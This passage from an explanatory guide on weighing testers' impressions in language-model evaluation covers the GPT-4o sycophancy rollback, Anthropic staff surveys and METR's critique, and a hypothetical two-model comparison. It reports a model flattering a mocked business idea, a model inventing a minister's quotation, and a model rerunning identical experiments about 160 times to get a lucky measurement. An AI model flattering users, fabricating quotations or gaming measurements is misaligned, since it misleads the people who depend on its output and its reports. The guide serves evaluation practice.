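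A tester who found the replies too eager to agree could have checked this quickly by writing 20 bad business plans, sending them to both versions of the model and asking colleagues to compare the replies blind. After the release, a user mockingly asked about a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Twenty prompts might not have exposed the problem, but users noticed it almost immediately.

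### What OpenAI said it would change

OpenAI promised to treat personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as possible reasons to block a launch, and to block launches based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give interactive testing more weight in final decisions, add sycophancy tests to its launch process, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the withdrawal, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

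The commitment doesn't specify how many testers have to object, how serious the objection must be or who decides. That makes it hard for outsiders to check whether OpenAI has kept it.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI then sped up its work on sycophancy tests and that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating. But in October the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The announcement linked to a memo with several goals, including a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year. So OpenAI did act on sycophancy, but it's unclear from these events whether a tester's doubt now counts for more when usage figures conflict with it.

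Withdrawing the update didn't fully solve the problem. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and those included the March version that the company had just restored. A team that counts on being able to return to an earlier version should test that version too.

### Staff surveys in system cards

Developers publish some of their staff's impressions in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a staff survey that the company used to help decide whether the model needed stricter safeguards. Anthropic wanted to know if the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the automated tests that the tests could no longer rule this out, so the company relied mainly on the opinions of 16 technical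 staff.

Anthropic asked them whether the model had a better than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months, given improvements to the software and tools around it. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Several of the last five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the result as 0 of 16.

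METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) corrects that figure. One of the five never directly answered the question, so fifteen people were below 50% and one was unknown. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

Contacting only the people who said yes could lower the number of yeses but not raise it, so the follow-up would have been biased even if every conversation had been fair. Some of the other eleven may also have misread the question, but nobody asked them.

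METR had further objections to the wording. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. The survey's title named the safety level in question, and one heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample, finer answer options and a description of how long each person had used the model. It did agree that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use. (Anthropic had the right to veto the review and did not use it.)

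Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so within three months. This time the company did not follow up, but it suspected the numbers would have fallen if it had. Publishing the original answers is an improvement, even if that comment encourages readers to discount them.

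Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview fell short of its threshold mainly from its own daily use of the model, as judged by the officer in charge of its scaling policy. It published examples of failures to explain this judgement. In one, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, mostly repeating identical code to try to get a lucky measurement. The examples clarify what staff meant, but Anthropic picked them to illustrate the model's limitations, so they can't show how common those limitations are.

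A separate section of the card describes staff impressions of the model's personality and behaviour, and labels them illustrative rather than evidence for or against the formal tests. The best of these impressions include the conditions of use, without which the engineers' reports would seem to contradict each other. Engineers who left the model to work alone for hours got more out of it, while some who worked alongside it found it too slow.

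Exact wording matters for numbers as well. The Mythos card reported a roughly fourfold gain in staff productivity, and Redwood Research complains in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that readers couldn't tell what this meant. It might mean that AI was as useful as having everyone work four times as fast at everything, or that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. The second claim is weaker if people used AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Anthropic included more survey results about Mythos in its card for Claude Opus 4.7. According to Zvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, staff put the model's chances of success on ambiguous week-long tasks at almost 50/50, which is more informative than a yes or no on whether it could replace a whole person.

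Buyers more often see testers' impressions in advertising. Anthropic's launch post for Claude Fable 5, for instance, quoted customers with early access. Such comments can suggest what to test, but sellers choose which ones to publish.

The briefing-note team can avoid the survey's problems with little effort. Before anyone discusses the results, each of the six members writes down how likely they think it is, from 0 to 100%, that B would need more correction than A in their own work. If someone questions one answer, they question all six.

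### Rules for raising and settling a concern

Anyone who has used the model or reads its output should be able to raise a concern without needing anyone else to agree. They attach a transcript and describe in a sentence what went wrong. If they can say only that something feels off, a colleague goes through their transcripts with them to find the replies that caused the feeling. Someone else then designs the follow-up test, because the person who raised the concern already expects a particular result.

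These rules would suit a small team, though the numbers are a matter of judgement:

| Concern | Follow-up | What blocks the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Vague: "something is off" | Find example replies within two working days and turn them into a claim that a test could disprove | Nothing yet, but the decision waits |
| Specific and tolerable: "it ignores word limits" | Run 20 fresh prompts on both models and code the replies blind | A gap above a limit set before the runs |
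| Severe: "it invented a quotation" | A second person checks the transcript and the source within a day | One confirmed case, until the team has a check that would catch the next one |

Only a test that could have detected the problem can resolve a tester's concern, so good results on other tests aren't enough. OpenAI had no test that could have detected sycophancy.

Twenty prompts are enough to find a common failure. If a failure occurs in 20% of replies, the chance of seeing it at least once is 99%. If it occurs in 5%, the chance drops to 64%, so after a clean result from 20 prompts, the team should treat the concern as resolved only if it could accept a failure that rare.

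More testing won't give enough assurance to a team that can't accept even one invented quotation. If a model invents a quotation in one note out of 500, a team that writes 200 notes a year has a 33% chance of getting at least one such note each year. Ruling out a failure rate that high would take about 1,500 runs without an invented quotation. It is more practical to ask whether anyone would catch the mistake before the note went out. If nobody would, the team shouldn't use the model for that task.

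In the hypothetical case, the rule applies to the model the team already uses. While coding the registered test, one coder notices that A has invented a quotation from a minister, and a second person confirms it. The team can't rely on switching to B to solve the problem, because the coders weren't looking for invented quotations and could have missed them in B's notes. The team decides that a person will check every quotation against the source, whichever model wrote the note.

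Whoever makes the final decision may overrule a concern, but should first write down the reason and sign it. The team should also keep a list of all concerns, including those that proved unfounded. After a year or two, the team will know how often its testers' hunches are right, a figure missing from the GPT-4o case.

### When readers and coders disagree

When two methods disagree, the team should first check whether they measured the same thing. Here the coders counted one kind of failure and the judges compared whole notes, so both results can be correct.

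It then helps to compare the coders' findings with the judges' preferences for the same notes. In the invented case, the coders had found a dropped instruction in the conversation behind B's note in 7 of the 40 pairs. The judges preferred A's note in five of those seven. In the other 33 pairs, they preferred B's note 22 times and A's 7 times, with four ties. Readers seem to like how B writes but dislike its lapses, so B might become the better choice if the team could prevent them. This explanation is only an idea for another test, because nobody planned the breakdown and seven pairs are very few.

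Combining the results into a single score would hide the conflict, and anyone who chose the weights after seeing the results would be choosing the winner. B leads with the judges by 12 pairs out of 40, or 30 percentage points, while A leads by 10 points on dropped instructions. With equal weights, B wins by 20 points, but if dropped instructions count four times as much as the judges' preferences, A wins by 10.

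The team had avoided this by writing a decision rule into the same dated note that added the blind comparison:

1. Switch to B only if the whole 95% interval for the gap in dropped instructions lies below 10 percentage points.
2. If B passes, the readers' preference decides.
3. If their preference is unclear, keep A.

This puts the burden of proof on B, which is reasonable because switching takes work and the team already knows how to handle A's habits. It also means the team will sometimes reject B when it is just as good as A. If both models really dropped instructions in 13% of conversations, the team would reject B more than a quarter of the time with a test of this size, assuming the same correlations as in the earlier calculations.

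The interval from the 40 script-by-script differences runs from about 2 to 18 points, so B fails and the team keeps A. A rule based only on the estimated gap would have been much more fragile, because the estimate was exactly 10 points and one fewer lapse by B would have made it 9.5.

The true gap is about as likely to be below 10 points as above it. The team can't yet rule out that B is unacceptable, but it hasn't shown that B is. Keeping A may also have a drawback, since readers may really prefer B's notes. The scripted users never corrected a mistake, whereas a real user who spots a broken word limit can often fix it with one more message.

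The sensible next step is to try B with a program that repeats the lasting instructions before each draft. The ten reserve scripts are enough for a first look, but a second decision would need a new registered test.

### A one-page report

The report should let someone who wasn't involved see what the team decided and check any number in it. The invented team's report follows. Labels starting with R refer to conversations in the registered test, P to pairs in the blind comparison, W to conversations in the web applications, and S to exploratory sessions.

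| Part | Entry | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Keep A. Review in six months, or sooner if either supplier changes its model. | Signed by the team leader |
| Rule | Switch only if the whole interval for the gap is below 10 points. | Dated note, written before anyone compared the models |
| What the team compared | A and B, same 40 scripts, five runs each | Versions, settings and system prompt attached |
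| Confirmatory: main outcome | Dropped instruction: A 16 of 200, B 36 of 200. Gap 10 points, interval 2 to 18. | R001 to R400; list of the 52 lapses |
| Confirmatory: secondary outcomes | Instruction never followed: A 9 of 200, B 11 of 200. Lost content: A 14 of 200, B 12 of 200. | Two lists of R numbers; results by type of note attached |
| Confirmatory: blind comparison | Judges preferred B in 24 pairs and A in 12, with 4 ties (p = 0.065). They guessed the model correctly in 28 of 40. | P01 to P40, with reasons |
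| Check in the web applications | Dropped instruction: A 1 of 10, B 2 of 10. Too few to compare. | W01 to W20 |
| Exploratory: earlier sessions | 24 failure notes in seven categories. These suggested the question. | S01-1 to S12-5 |
| Exploratory: found during the test | Judges preferred A in 5 of the 7 pairs where B had dropped an instruction. A invented one quotation. | List of P numbers; R217 |
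| Concerns and outcomes | Tester 1, dropped instructions: tested, B did worse. Coder 2, invented quotation: confirmed, team now checks every quotation. | Concern log, entries 1 and 2 |
| Departures from the plan | Added the blind comparison and the decision rule before comparing the models. | Dated note |
| Remaining uncertainty | True gap could be as small as 2 points. Scripted users never corrected a mistake. Readers may prefer B. | |

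The exploratory rows contain counts but no percentages, because readers tend to compare any two percentages on the same page. If a row said "40%" instead of "24 notes from 60 conversations", readers would soon treat it as a failure rate, which those sessions can't establish.

Every count in the confirmatory rows links to a list of transcripts. Before the report goes out, a colleague who took no part in the coding picks five of the 52 lapses at random and checks them against the codebook, along with five conversations that the coders had passed. If any of the ten looks miscoded, the coders recheck the count before anyone acts on it.
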